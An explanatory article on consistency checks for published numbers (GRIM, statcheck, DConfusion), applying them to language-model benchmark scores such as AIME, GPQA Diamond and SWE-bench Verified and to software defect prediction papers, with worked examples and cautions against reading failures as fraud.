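# Arithmetic and granularity checks on machine-learning results tables

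## How arithmetic checks on published numbers work

Arithmetic checks on published numbers test whether the figures in a paper could all be true together. They don't require access to the data, because the printed mean, the sample size and simple division are often enough to prove that something is wrong. Many of these checks come from psychology and medicine, where the people who use them call the field forensic metascience. They also suit machine learning, where researchers present most of their findings in results tables that list the scores of several methods on one or more datasets. Research agents, which are AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them, now produce such tables too, sometimes with no one checking the numbers before readers see them.

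### The GRIM test

The best-known check is the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017. If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, the mean is a whole number divided by 28. The possible means are therefore 1/28 apart, or about 0.036. This spacing is the granularity of the mean. Two-decimal figures are only 0.01 apart, so most of them don't match any possible mean rounded to two decimals.

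Brown and Heathers illustrated the test with a made-up study in which 28 people drank a cherry-flavoured drink and then rated how strongly they believed that pigs can fly. The reported mean was 5.19. The check goes like this:

1. Multiply the mean by the sample size: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
2. Take the whole numbers on either side, 145 and 146.
3. Divide each by 28, which gives 5.1786 and 5.2143.
4. Round to two decimals, as the paper did: 5.18 and 5.21.
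5. Compare with the printed figure. Neither is 5.19.

So no set of 28 whole-number answers has that mean.

There is another way to put the same test, and it carries over to other kinds of number. A printed figure stands for a range of exact values, its rounding interval. The figure 5.19 stands for anything from 5.185 up to, but not including, 5.195. For a mean M with D decimal places and N answers, the total has to satisfy

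(M − 0.5 × 10^(−D)) × N ≤ total < (M + 0.5 × 10^(−D)) × N

and the mean fails if no whole number fits. Here the total would have to lie between 145.18 and 145.46. A checker who forgets the rounding interval and treats printed figures as exact will find "errors" in almost every paper.

The test catches fewer errors as samples grow. Scrutiny's *GRIM*, the guide to a software package that automates the test, gives the chance that a random figure fails as (10^D − N) / 10^D, where D is the number of decimal places and N is the number of answers, or zero once N reaches 10^D. With two decimals, that chance is 72% for 28 answers and 30% for 70, and from 100 answers upwards practically everything passes. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a number is right. Checking several numbers together is more effective. With 75 answers, a single random mean passes 75% of the time, but six random means all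 pass only about 18% of the time.

Brown and Heathers applied the test to 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. Most had no suitable data, or samples too large for the test to detect inconsistencies. Of the 71 articles they could test, 36 contained at least one inconsistent mean. They judged the problems minor in 15 of these 36 and substantial in 16. In some of the worst articles, more than half of the testable values failed.

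A program called statcheck similarly checks p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Psychology papers usually report it alongside the test statistic and degrees of freedom that determine it, so statcheck can recalculate the p-value from those numbers. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on 30,717 articles. Of the articles with tests it could read, half had at least one p-value that did not match, and one in eight had a mismatch that changed whether the result counted as significant.

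Statcheck also allows for rounding. A reported t statistic of 2.0 may stand for anything between 1.95 and 2.05. With 28 degrees of freedom, 2.0 gives p = 0.055 but 2.05 gives p = 0.0498, so statcheck accepts a printed "p < .05". The program raises false alarms when authors have adjusted a p-value for running many tests. It also misses most results in tables because it searches for one fixed style of sentence, and that alone makes it a poor fit for machine learning.

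### The parts of a results table

Here is a typical results table with invented numbers. Each score is the mean accuracy, in per cent, of three runs.

| Method | Dataset A (n = 200) | Dataset B (n = 500) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.2 ± 0.8 | 64.2 ± 0.2 | 67.7 |
| New method | 74.7 ± 0.8 | 67.0 ± 0.4 | 70.8 |

Each dataset has a test set of n held-out examples on which the researchers score a model. Accuracy is the share of those examples that the model gets right. The baseline is the existing method that the researchers measure their gain against. Training usually involves random choices, and a number called the seed fixes them, so "three seeds" means three repeated runs. The figure after the plus-minus sign describes how uncertain or variable the score is. The last column is the average across the datasets.

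Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the total number of answers. The University of Edinburgh's *Error bars*, notes for a machine-learning course, scores a wrong answer as one and a right answer as zero, and takes the mean of these scores as the error rate. GRIM needs whole-number data like this. A single run on dataset A can score 71.0 or 71.5 but nothing in between. The 71.2 in the table is possible only because it pools three runs, with 427 right answers out of 600. A printed 71.1 would be inconsistent, since 426 out of 600 is 71.0 and 427 rounds to 71.2.

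Percentages also help the checker. An accuracy of 71.2% is 0.712 as a proportion, which has three decimals, so the test keeps some power up to 1,000 answers, or up to 10,000 if the percentage is printed to two decimals. The test still can't check the dataset B column, because three runs on 500 examples make 1,500 answers. That is more than the thousand values a one-decimal percentage can take, so no figure in the column could fail.

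Precision and recall, two common scores for yes-or-no predictions, are also ratios of counts, taken from the confusion matrix, which lists the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. A reader can check the average column and the gain over the baseline, which are not counts, by recomputing them from the cells, to within rounding. The new method's cells, 74.7 and 67.0, average to 70.85, and because each cell has its own rounding interval, a printed average of either 70.8 or 70.9 is consistent with them. A running time or a continuous loss has no useful granularity.

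The plus-minus figure is harder to check because the reader must first know what it measures. Counts do constrain it, and GRIMMER, a relative of GRIM, tests standard deviations. Suppose the baseline's three runs on dataset A scored 70.5, 71.0 and 72.0. Their standard deviation, the spread of individual runs, is 0.8. The standard error, the uncertainty of their mean, is 0.4. The uncertainty in one model's score from testing on only 200 examples, also a standard error, would be about 3.2. Any of the three could legitimately appear in the same cell. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, papers are sometimes unclear about which kind they show. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, quotes the 2024 author checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which tells authors to make clear whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error and what variability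 it captures.

### Impossible and merely unlikely

A number is inconsistent when it breaks a hard constraint, so the experiment as described could not have produced it. A number is implausible when it is possible but very unlikely, given the measurement noise, the baselines or the known limits of the task. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) reviews checks of both kinds, and its cases show that checks for implausibility take much more judgement.

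A psychology paper claimed that people behave more generously at higher elevations. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, noticed that the means in its summary table differed a good deal while the standard deviations were almost identical. This can happen by chance, so Simonsohn simulated random sampling to see how often the standard deviations would be so similar. The answer was 1.3% of the time, but it fell to 0.015% after he corrected for the different scales the studies used. Both results look bad for the paper, but the first is almost ninety times the second because of a choice the analyst made. GRIM involves no such choice once the sample size and the kind of data are certain.

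One investigation can use both kinds of check. Checkers using GRIM, GRIMMER and other methods found at least 150 inconsistencies and impossibilities in four papers from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab. Another study from the lab reported how many carrots a group of children aged three to five had eaten. The checkers examined it with SPRITE, a program that searches for data sets that fit a printed mean and standard deviation. The reconstruction implied that some of the children had eaten 46 carrots or more, which the checkers judged implausible based on what they knew about small children.

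In machine learning, a suspiciously large gain over the baseline is implausible enough to deserve a closer look, but it may be a discovery. That explanation is ruled out when no whole number of correct answers could produce the reported accuracy.

### How a correct number can fail

A failed test proves that the printed numbers are inconsistent with the checker's assumptions, but the assumptions may be wrong. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, a July 2026 commentary, lists the conditions under which GRIM is valid and collects cases in which critics overlooked them.

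The first step in checking a mean is to get the sample size right. This is the number of answers behind that particular mean, which may be smaller than the number of people in the study. The guide to scrutiny describes a study of 40 people that reported group means of 5.3 and 4.71 without giving the group sizes. Two groups of 20 could not produce a mean of 4.71, but groups of 17 and 23 could produce both means, as could two other uneven splits. The same problem arises in machine learning when researchers drop a few examples from a test set or score only part of it.

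A subtler mistake is to use too small a divisor for composite scores. Wisman and Shrira reported experiments suggesting that men can smell women's sexual arousal. Sakaluk ran GRIM-style checks that treated each man's rating of attractiveness as one whole number, and found several means impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each rating was itself an average of two or three ratings, so the right divisor was two or three times the number of participants. With that divisor, some of those means became possible. Testing the 71.2 in the table above against 200 answers instead of 600 would likewise flag a correct number as impossible.

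A failed check does not indicate an error if the data are continuous. Critics often treat age as a whole number of years, although researchers may have calculated it from dates of birth. Quality-of-life indices may contain weights or transformed scores. The test would also be unreliable for a benchmark that awards partial credit, unless the checker knew the size of the steps.

The result of a check also depends on rounding. With 16 answers, a mean of 3.4 passes if the authors rounded to one decimal place but fails if they had 3.40 and dropped the zero. Exact halves are harder to check because software packages round them differently. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* discusses a trial of relaxation for cancer patients with 40 people in each arm and reported means of 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest totals, 227 and 231, give exactly 5.675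 and 5.775. Under the usual rule these round up to 5.68 and 5.78, so the commentary classes the printed means as "borderline failures". That seems too strict. By default, scrutiny accepts an exact half rounded either way, as Brown and Heathers' own protocol does, and both means then pass. The trial article was retracted after concerns about its data and p-values, but these two means are poor evidence against it.

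The commentary advises including the conditions in the verdict, as in "the mean is inconsistent *if* the scores were whole numbers and the sample size is correct." This wording is clumsy, but it lets the authors know exactly what they would have to show to resolve the inconsistency.

### A question to the authors

If a number fails the check even though the assumptions hold, there is a mistake, but the arithmetic doesn't show where. If a mean of 5.19 fails for a sample of 28, either figure could be wrong. The pattern of failures can help locate the mistake. One bad cell in a large table is probably a typing error, but if every method fails on one dataset and passes on the others, the stated size of that test set is more likely to be wrong.

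The best evidence on causes comes from Brown and Heathers, who requested the data behind the 21 articles with moderate or substantial problems. They received data or enough information to settle the matter for nine articles, and all nine contained at least one real reporting error. The causes were mostly ordinary mistakes. Several authors had given the wrong sample size, often because they had counted people they left out of the analysis. One had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet formula, so the calculation for the second group included the first group's mean as a data point. Others had copied figures wrongly. In one of the articles, Brown and Heathers had themselves mistaken a composite score for a single answer, although the article had other errors.

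Even a small inconsistency is worth asking about, because a mundane cause can still have serious effects. Three of the nine articles needed extensive corrections, and one author, while preparing the data to send, discovered a serious error in the analysis that the test had not flagged.

An accusation of fraud based on a failed check alone would be premature. In Polytechnique Insights' *How to spot errors in medical research publications*, Heathers says such analysis is meant to adjust trust by evaluating consistency and is "not designed to 'find fraud'". Crone and Green likewise hold that anomalies alone don't establish misconduct. The same caution applies in machine learning. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019), 262 of 2,456 results failed a consistency check, and the cause could be as simple as a miscopied figure.

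Fraud is one possible explanation for a failed check, and only the underlying records can confirm it or rule it out. Five of the 21 psychology authors refused to share theirs, and four promised data that had not arrived when Brown and Heathers published. In machine learning, the records to ask for are an experiment's run files, meaning its logs, result files and code.

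## Accuracy scores on language-model benchmarks of known size

Papers about language models mostly report accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that anyone can look up. The checker can therefore get the sample size, the biggest doubt in a GRIM-style check, without relying on the paper. A score from one run has to match a whole number of correct answers out of the known total. Applied naively, the check rejects many genuine scores, because developers often run a benchmark several times, leave out some questions, or both.

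### The size of the test set

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-question contest for strong secondary-school students. The organisers set two versions a year, so "AIME 2025" normally means 30 problems.

GPQA Diamond, the smallest of three nested sets, has 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts with PhDs. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists 448 questions for GPQA Main and 546 for GPQA Extended, so the denominator is unclear when a paper mentions only "GPQA".

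SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. In each one, a model gets a real software project and a description of a problem, and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench to arrive at these 500. The original has 2,294 tasks, according to the SWE-bench paper. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

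The developers of the strongest models are dropping some of these tests. OpenAI no longer evaluates its models on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has no section on AIME, GPQA or SWE-bench Verified. But research papers still use them, and the same arithmetic will apply to their replacements.

### The chance that an invented score passes

A percentage printed to D decimals can take 100 × 10^D + 1 values. With one decimal, that makes 1,001 values from 0.0 to 100.0. A single run on n questions has only n + 1 possible outcomes, from none right to all right. If someone invents a score by picking a printable value at random, the chance that it passes is therefore at most

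(n + 1) / (100 × 10^D + 1)

and it becomes a certainty once n reaches 100 × 10^D. This is the GRIM formula from the previous section turned round to give passes instead of failures, with small corrections for the two ends of the scale.

| Questions | Invented score passes, one decimal | Invented score passes, two decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (AIME) | 3% | 0.3% |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 20% | 2% |
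| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 50% | 5% |
| 2,294 (original SWE-bench) | 100% | 23% |
| 12,000 (MMLU-Pro) | 100% | 100% |

With 500 tasks, the check takes no calculation. Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a one-decimal score from a single run must end in an even digit. With 12,000 questions, about a dozen different counts of correct answers round to the same one-decimal score, so the check is useless unless the paper reports a third decimal.

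If someone invents several scores independently, the chance that they all pass is the product of the individual chances. Three invented one-decimal scores on GPQA Diamond all pass less than 1% of the time, and ten on SWE-bench Verified all pass about 0.1% of the time.

These figures apply to scores invented carelessly. Whole-number scores such as 62.0 and 65.0 always pass on SWE-bench Verified. If someone invents 62.4 and adds a zero to make it 62.40, the second decimal provides no further check. Anyone who knows the benchmark's size can invent a passing score by choosing a number of correct answers and dividing by that size. A real score copied from the wrong row of a table also passes, since it was a possible score.

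### Scores averaged over several runs

Language-model output is usually partly random, so the same model gets different questions right on different runs. Researchers often ask every question several times and report the average score. With k runs on n questions there are kn answers, so the spacing between possible scores shrinks from 1/n to 1/(kn).

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report that the model DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. The benchmark has 30 problems, so the model can't have scored 79.8% in one run. The nearest possible scores are 23 out of 30, which is 76.7%, and 24 out of 30, which is 80.0%. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers collected 64 responses to each problem, or 1,920 in all. Either 1,532 or 1,533 correct responses out of 1,920 rounds to 79.8%.

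This explains the apparent failure, but it would explain any other failure too, because every one-decimal score is possible with 1,920 answers. The one-decimal check can't rule out any score once results are averaged over 34 runs on AIME, six on GPQA Diamond or two on SWE-bench Verified. A second decimal would help with the AIME score, since an invented score would then pass only 19% of the time. It wouldn't help on GPQA Diamond, where 64 responses per question make 12,672 answers, enough for every two-decimal score to be possible.

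The check is more useful for the three or five runs that many papers report. Three runs on AIME produce 90 answers, so a score invented to one decimal place would pass about 9% of the time. With five runs, it would pass about 15% of the time.

A checker can also work backwards from a score to the smallest possible number of runs. A score of 79.8% on 30 problems requires at least 14 runs, with 335 correct answers out of 420. A paper that reported 79.8% from five runs would be inconsistent.

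In a majority vote, the model answers each problem many times but submits only its most common answer. Guo and colleagues also report a majority-vote score for AIME 2024. The possible scores are 1/30 apart, however many responses go into each vote.

Repeated runs with the same seed can give identical scores, so averaging them doesn't always make the spacing between possible scores finer. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 up to 16 times each with the same fixed seed. For the smallest model, the average stopped changing after a single run in 37 of 48 combinations of seed and benchmark. The spacing in those cases stays at 1/n, even though the researchers could truthfully report 16 runs. A check that used 1/(kn) wouldn't flag a correct score, but it would accept some impossible ones.

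### Eight published scores

The next table tests eight scores from 2025 and 2026 on the simplest assumption, that someone ran the whole benchmark once.

| Model | Benchmark | Printed score (%) | Nearest possible scores in one run (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 71.2, 71.7 | fails |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SWE-bench Verified | 49.2 | 49.2 | passes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 70.3 | 70.2, 70.4 | fails |
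| GPT-4.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 54.6 | 54.6 | passes |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | 94.6 | 93.3, 96.7 | fails |
| Claude Mythos 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.4, 95.6 | fails |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPQA Diamond | 96.3 | 96.0, 96.5 | fails |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 97.00 | 97.00 | passes |

Five of the eight fail, but there is no sign that any of the five is wrong. One of the others passes only by accident.

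The 64 responses per question explain DeepSeek-R1's 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. Its 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified equals 246 tasks out of 500. Guo and colleagues don't give a number of runs for this benchmark, but their tables suggest one. They list scores for ten models, including earlier stages of DeepSeek-R1 and several competitors, and nine of the scores end in an even digit. If these were averages over two or more runs, about half should end in an odd digit, and the chance of nine even endings would be one in 512. So DeepSeek almost certainly ran the full set once for each of those nine models.

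The tenth score, 48.9% for OpenAI's o1, has a last digit that is impossible in one run on 500 tasks. It is also the only score in the row that DeepSeek didn't measure, and the only one from a different protocol. Guo and colleagues copied it from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

#### Excluded tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but developers often use fewer because some tasks don't run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, lists the variations on its methodology page, *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI uses 484 tasks, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

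The 489 tasks are enough to explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3%, since 344 out of 489 rounds to that score. Averaging over repeated runs would also explain it, and *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news report on the model's release, describes the score as an average over 16 trials.

GPT-4.1's score of 54.6% passes the check only by coincidence. It equals exactly 273 tasks out of 500, but OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that it left out 23 tasks that could not run on its infrastructure. One run on the remaining 477 could give 54.5% or 54.7%, but not 54.6%. OpenAI adds that the score would be 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures, but one run on 500 tasks can't produce that figure either. The two percentages are consistent with each other, and together they imply that GPT-4.1 solved between 260.25 and 260.68 tasks, which makes sense only as an average.

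The rest of OpenAI's table supports this. It lists SWE-bench Verified scores for seven models, but only o3-mini's 49.3% fits a single run on 477 tasks. Averaging over several runs would explain the other six, but the announcement omits the number of runs, so readers can't use it to test these scores.

#### Runs that nobody counted in print

The same problem affects OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). The announcement gives the number of SWE-bench tasks, 477, but not the number of runs. A single run on those tasks cannot produce GPT-5's reported 74.9%, because the nearest possible scores are 74.8% and 75.1%. Its 94.6% on AIME 2025 requires at least eight runs (227 correct answers out of 240). Eight is plausible, but many other numbers of runs also fit, and choosing one because it fits does not test the reported score.

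Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and 96.1% at two settings in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, with Gemini 3.8 Flash next at 95.3%. None of these scores is possible with one or two runs of the 198 questions. All three are possible with three runs, as 572, 571 and 566 correct answers out of 594. Three runs is only a guess, but if the number of runs were listed beside the scores, readers could check the scores against it.

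The scoring protocol for Claude Mythos 5 is documented, but it is easy to miss. R&D World (2026) compiled a table from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes with new models. The table lists 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified for Mythos 5, which is impossible in a single run because it would require 477.5 correct answers on the benchmark's 500 tasks. Digital Applied (2026), a summary of the system card, states that Anthropic's scores are averages over five trials unless the card notes otherwise. Five trials produce 2,500 answers, and either 2,387 or 2,388 correct ones would round to 95.5%. The table also lists 93.9% for the earlier Mythos Preview, which is impossible in a single run too. R&D World took that score from a different card, so a checker would have to look up the protocol there before applying the same explanation.

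Scores are easier to check when they are reported to two decimals. On *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from Vals AI, another independent tester, Claude Opus 5 scores 97.00%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.20%. These scores correspond to 485, 482 and 481 tasks out of 500. Three random two-decimal scores would all match whole numbers of tasks about once in 8,000 tries.

#### A failure that repeated runs don't explain

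Epoch AI argues that leaving out its 16 unreliable tasks hardly matters. It says that on the public SWE-bench leaderboard, GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. Neither percentage matches a whole number of solved tasks. Out of 500 tasks, solving 299 gives 59.8% and solving 300 gives 60.0%. Out of 484, solving 289 gives 59.7% and solving 290 gives 59.9%.

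Averaging is an unlikely explanation, because the command that SWE-bench (2025) published for reproducing the GPT-5 mini result runs the benchmark only once. But both percentages are possible if they are swapped, since 299 out of 500 is 59.8% and 290 out of 484 is 59.9%. GPT-5 mini would then have solved nine of the 16 excluded tasks, which is consistent with Epoch AI's remark that various leaderboard runs had together solved 11 of them. Someone most likely swapped the two figures while writing the page, and the leaderboard's result files would show whether that happened. The swap doesn't affect Epoch AI's argument, because the difference is still a tenth of a point.

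### Refusals, weights and partial credit

Testers have to decide how to score tasks that a model refuses. When Claude Fable 5.1 refuses a task on safety grounds, an older Claude model can answer in its place. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores both with this help and with every assisted task counted as a failure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a command-line terminal, the two scores are 85.02% and 79.03%, which match 227 and 211 of 267 tasks. The drop of 16 is possible because the older model helped on 23 tasks. On SRE Bench, the scores are 22.90% and 10.69%, which match 60 and 28 of 262 tasks, and the older model helped on 195. When the number of tasks is published, a checker can test both scores and the difference between them.

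*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports Vals AI's scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, as 93.18% with help and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The lower score matches 110 correct answers. The higher one would require 184.5, so it looks like an average of two runs, with 369 correct answers out of 396. Four runs would also fit, but three or five would not.

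Vals AI also publishes an overall index that combines several benchmarks, on which Fable 5.1 scores 67.87%. The index doesn't correspond to a single number of correct answers, so a checker would need every component and its weight. The same goes for GPT-5's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with images, because OpenAI averaged the scores from two versions of the benchmark. The check also fails when a benchmark gives partial credit. Guo and colleagues report 92.2 for DeepSeek-R1 on DROP, a reading test that gives partial credit to answers that overlap with the right one, so the total needn't be a whole number.

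Weighted scores sometimes allow a different check. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs in which each job is weighted by its price, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 announcement reports both the money each model earned and its share of the total. On one subset of the jobs, GPT-4.1 earned $34,000, or 14.4%, which implies a total of about $236,000. GPT-4o's $29,000 and 12.4% imply nearly the same total. But o1's figures are $29,000 and 9.7%, which imply a total of about $300,000. Unless o1 attempted a different set of jobs, one of its two figures is wrong.

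### What a paper has to state

None of the missing facts would take up much room. To make an accuracy score testable, a paper has to give:

- the exact version or subset of the benchmark, and how many questions remained after any exclusions;
- the number of runs, and whether the score is their average, the best of them or a majority vote;
- how an answer earns credit, with the weights if the score combines several parts;
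- how refusals, crashes and time-outs count;
- enough decimals for the number of answers, or simply the number of correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues call for papers to state the number of runs for a different reason: scores move noticeably when it changes. They also want papers to document details such as the order of the answer options, which shifted scores on GPQA Diamond by more than five percentage points in most of their comparisons. Readers need those details to reproduce a score but not to run the granularity check, because those details don't change the number of questions.

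Some evaluators already publish the number of questions and runs, which the check needs. The *GPQA* documentation in Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark code, labels its results "198 samples, 1 epoch", meaning one run on the full Diamond set. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* page specifies five attempts at each of 198 questions, with the score calculated across all 990 responses. With 990 responses, an invented score passes the check 99% of the time if it has one decimal and 10% of the time if it has two, so the check is worth running only on scores with at least two decimals.

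## Software defect papers: rebuilding the counts behind the scores

Papers on software defect prediction usually report several scores for the same set of predictions, so a checker can test whether those scores are consistent with one another. A language-model paper often reports only one score per model and benchmark, which can only be checked against the number of questions. The earliest large audit of numbers in machine-learning papers came from defect prediction.

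Software defect researchers train models to predict which parts of a program contain bugs, so that developers know where to look first. These parts, called modules, may be files, classes or functions, and most have no known defect. In PC2, a NASA dataset, only 23 of 5,589 modules are defective. A model that labelled every module defect-free would be 99.6% accurate but would find none of the defective ones, so defect papers report other scores besides accuracy.

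### The confusion matrix

Those other scores come from the confusion matrix, which sorts a model's predictions into four counts. Bowes, Hall and Gray (2012), in *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models which report multiple performance measures*, give an example with 150 modules:

| | Actually defective | Actually sound |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defective | 33 true positives | 2 false positives |
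| Predicted sound | 17 false negatives | 98 true negatives |

The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged modules that really are defective: 33 / 35 = 0.94.
- Recall is the share of defective modules that the model flags: 33 / 50 = 0.66.
- The false positive rate is the share of sound modules that the model wrongly flags: 2 / 100 = 0.02.
- Accuracy is (33 + 98) / 150 = 0.87.

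Many papers also report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number (here 0.78). The matrix also gives d, the share of modules that are defective (here 50 / 150, or 0.33). This share depends only on the dataset, so all models tested on the same modules must have the same d.

### Working backwards from three scores

Few defect papers print the confusion matrix. Bowes, Hall and Gray (2014), in *DConfusion*, describe a way to rebuild it from the scores that a paper does print, and a program of the same name that automates this. They used it on 600 models from 42 studies. They originally wanted to compare models that had been reported with different kinds of scores, and they found errors in the papers while doing so.

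The method treats each cell as a proportion of all modules, so the four cells add up to 1. Three suitable scores are then enough to work out all four. Suppose a paper gives precision p, recall r and false positive rate f:

1. The model flags a share r of the defective modules, so the true positives are d × r.
2. It also flags a share f of the sound modules, so the false positives are (1 − d) × f.
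3. By the definition of precision, the false positives must also equal the true positives times (1 − p) / p, which is d × r × (1 − p) / p.
4. Setting the two expressions for the false positives equal and solving for d gives

d = pf / (pf + r(1 − p))

With a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.10, the share of defective modules, d, is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28), or about 17.6%. Suppose the paper reports these scores for KC3, another NASA dataset. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Trainable Models for Software Defect Prediction* (Bowes, 2013), a thesis that includes a near-final version of the DConfusion paper, lists KC3 as having 458 modules, 9% of them defective. With that share, a model with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of only 0.41. Either one of the scores is wrong or the test data was not the KC3 that Bowes lists.

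The second explanation is a real possibility. Another paper gives the defective share of its version of KC3 as 6.3%. Researchers clean these datasets in different ways and don't always describe what they removed, so a checker who looks up the share elsewhere may be using the wrong one.

The number of decimals matters too. If the paper had printed 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, each figure would stand for a wide range of values. The share d could then be anything from 7.5% to 30%, so 9% would be possible. With two decimals, d must lie between 16.5% and 18.8%.

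### When three scores can contradict each other

Any three values between 0 and 1 for precision, recall and false positive rate are consistent with each other, because the formula always gives a valid d, the defective share of the dataset. The check therefore works only if the checker has a fourth number, such as the dataset's known defective share.

Some other sets of three scores can fail the check without any outside information. A model with precision and recall both at 0.90 can't have an accuracy of 0.50. It misses a tenth of the defective modules and raises an equal number of false alarms, so its errors equal 20% of the defective modules and can't exceed 20% of all modules.

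The error rate, which is the share of all predictions that are wrong, gives a similar check. It is a weighted average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of defective modules that the model misses), so it has to lie between them. It also gives the defective share:

d = (error rate − false positive rate) / (false negative rate − false positive rate)

In 2005, Seliya, Khoshgoftaar and Zhong reported an error rate of 0.1615, a false positive rate of 0.1304 and a false negative rate of 0.2830. These rates imply that the proportion of defective modules, d, is 0.2038, which matches the dataset's 106 defective modules out of 520. The rates also correspond to whole numbers of errors, 30 missed defective modules and 54 false alarms, so the result passes every test possible with these numbers.

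Defect papers often average their scores over repeated experiments, and averaged scores may not satisfy the formulas exactly. Bowes tested how much this matters by training three kinds of model on 12 NASA datasets, with ten repeats of each experiment. Bowes then rebuilt the confusion matrix from the averaged scores, and the other scores computed from it were off by at most 0.0036. The relative error exceeded 1% in only 14 of 1,944 comparisons, all of them on the two datasets with the smallest shares of defective modules.

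That is reassuring for averages over whole experiments. But each experiment split the data into ten parts, used each part once as the test set, and added up the counts from all ten before calculating any scores. This test therefore doesn't cover the common practice of calculating scores for each part and then averaging them.

### Errors with a known cause

Bowes and colleagues learned the causes of several failures by emailing the authors when the numbers didn't work. Wang and Li confirmed that a typing error in their paper had labelled false alarms as false positives. Two other papers had used their own definitions, one of precision and the other of sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate). Both stated their definitions, so the numbers were not wrong, but a checker who applied the standard formulas would have reported an error.

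The most serious case was an influential 2008 paper in which Elish and Elish tested support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on four NASA datasets. On one of them, CM1, they reported an accuracy of 0.9069, a precision of 0.9066 and a recall of 1.0000. These scores imply that 90.4% of the modules were defective, but the paper gave the share as 9.7%. The two figures add up to almost exactly 100%, as do the corresponding figures for the other three datasets.

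The scores therefore measured how well the models recognised *sound* modules, which is easy when nine modules in ten are sound. Bowes and colleagues got no reply to several emails before their 2012 paper came out, but according to the later version in the thesis, the original authors eventually confirmed that the scores were for sound modules. In the rebuilt matrices, the models found about 7% of the defective modules on one dataset, 3% on two others and none on the fourth.

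The printed scores were all correct, but they would have given a reader entirely the wrong idea of how good the models were. GRIM can't find this kind of error because it tests each number separately, and each was possible by itself.

### The 2019 audit

Li, Shepperd and Guo (2019) had to rebuild the confusion matrices in 49 papers to compare the papers' results in *A Systematic Review of Unsupervised Learning Techniques for Software Defect Prediction*. The papers dated from 2000 to early 2018 and contained 2,456 results. So many of the matrices were impossible that Shepperd and a larger group wrote a separate audit, *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*.

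A result counted as inconsistent if it broke any of six rules:

| Rule | What counts as a failure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rebuilt value is outside its possible range, such as a negative count | 171 |
| 2 | The rebuilt share of defective modules is zero | 7 |
| 3 | The rebuilt share differs from the reported one by more than 0.1 | 60 |
| 4 | A rebuilt score differs from the printed one by more than 0.05 | 3 |
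| 5 | The formulas have no solution | 19 |
| 6 | The paper contradicts itself in some other obvious way | 2 |

Li and colleagues illustrate rule 5 with a false positive rate and a false negative rate that are both 0.24, alongside an error rate of 0.13. The error rate is a weighted average of the other two, so it should also be 0.24. One paper failed rule 6 because it described a dataset with 134 defective modules but printed a matrix with 46 true positives and 15 false negatives, which add up to only 61 defective modules.

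In total, 262 results failed, or 10.7%. The rate was 16% among the 1,633 results that the reviewers could check at all.

#### Tolerances

DConfusion allows for rounding by also trying values 0.01 above and below each score. A score rounded to two decimals is at most 0.005 from the exact value, so this is already generous. Rule 4 of the audit allows a margin of 0.05, ten times that maximum rounding error, which probably explains why only three results broke the rule.

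Rule 3 is looser still. In the example above, the rebuilt share of defective modules was 17.6% and the dataset's share was 9%. They differ by 8.6 percentage points, so the audit would have passed this result. When the dataset's share is 9%, rule 3 accepts any rebuilt share up to 19%. A quarter of the results in the review came from datasets where the share was about 12% or less, and on these the rule can miss very large errors.

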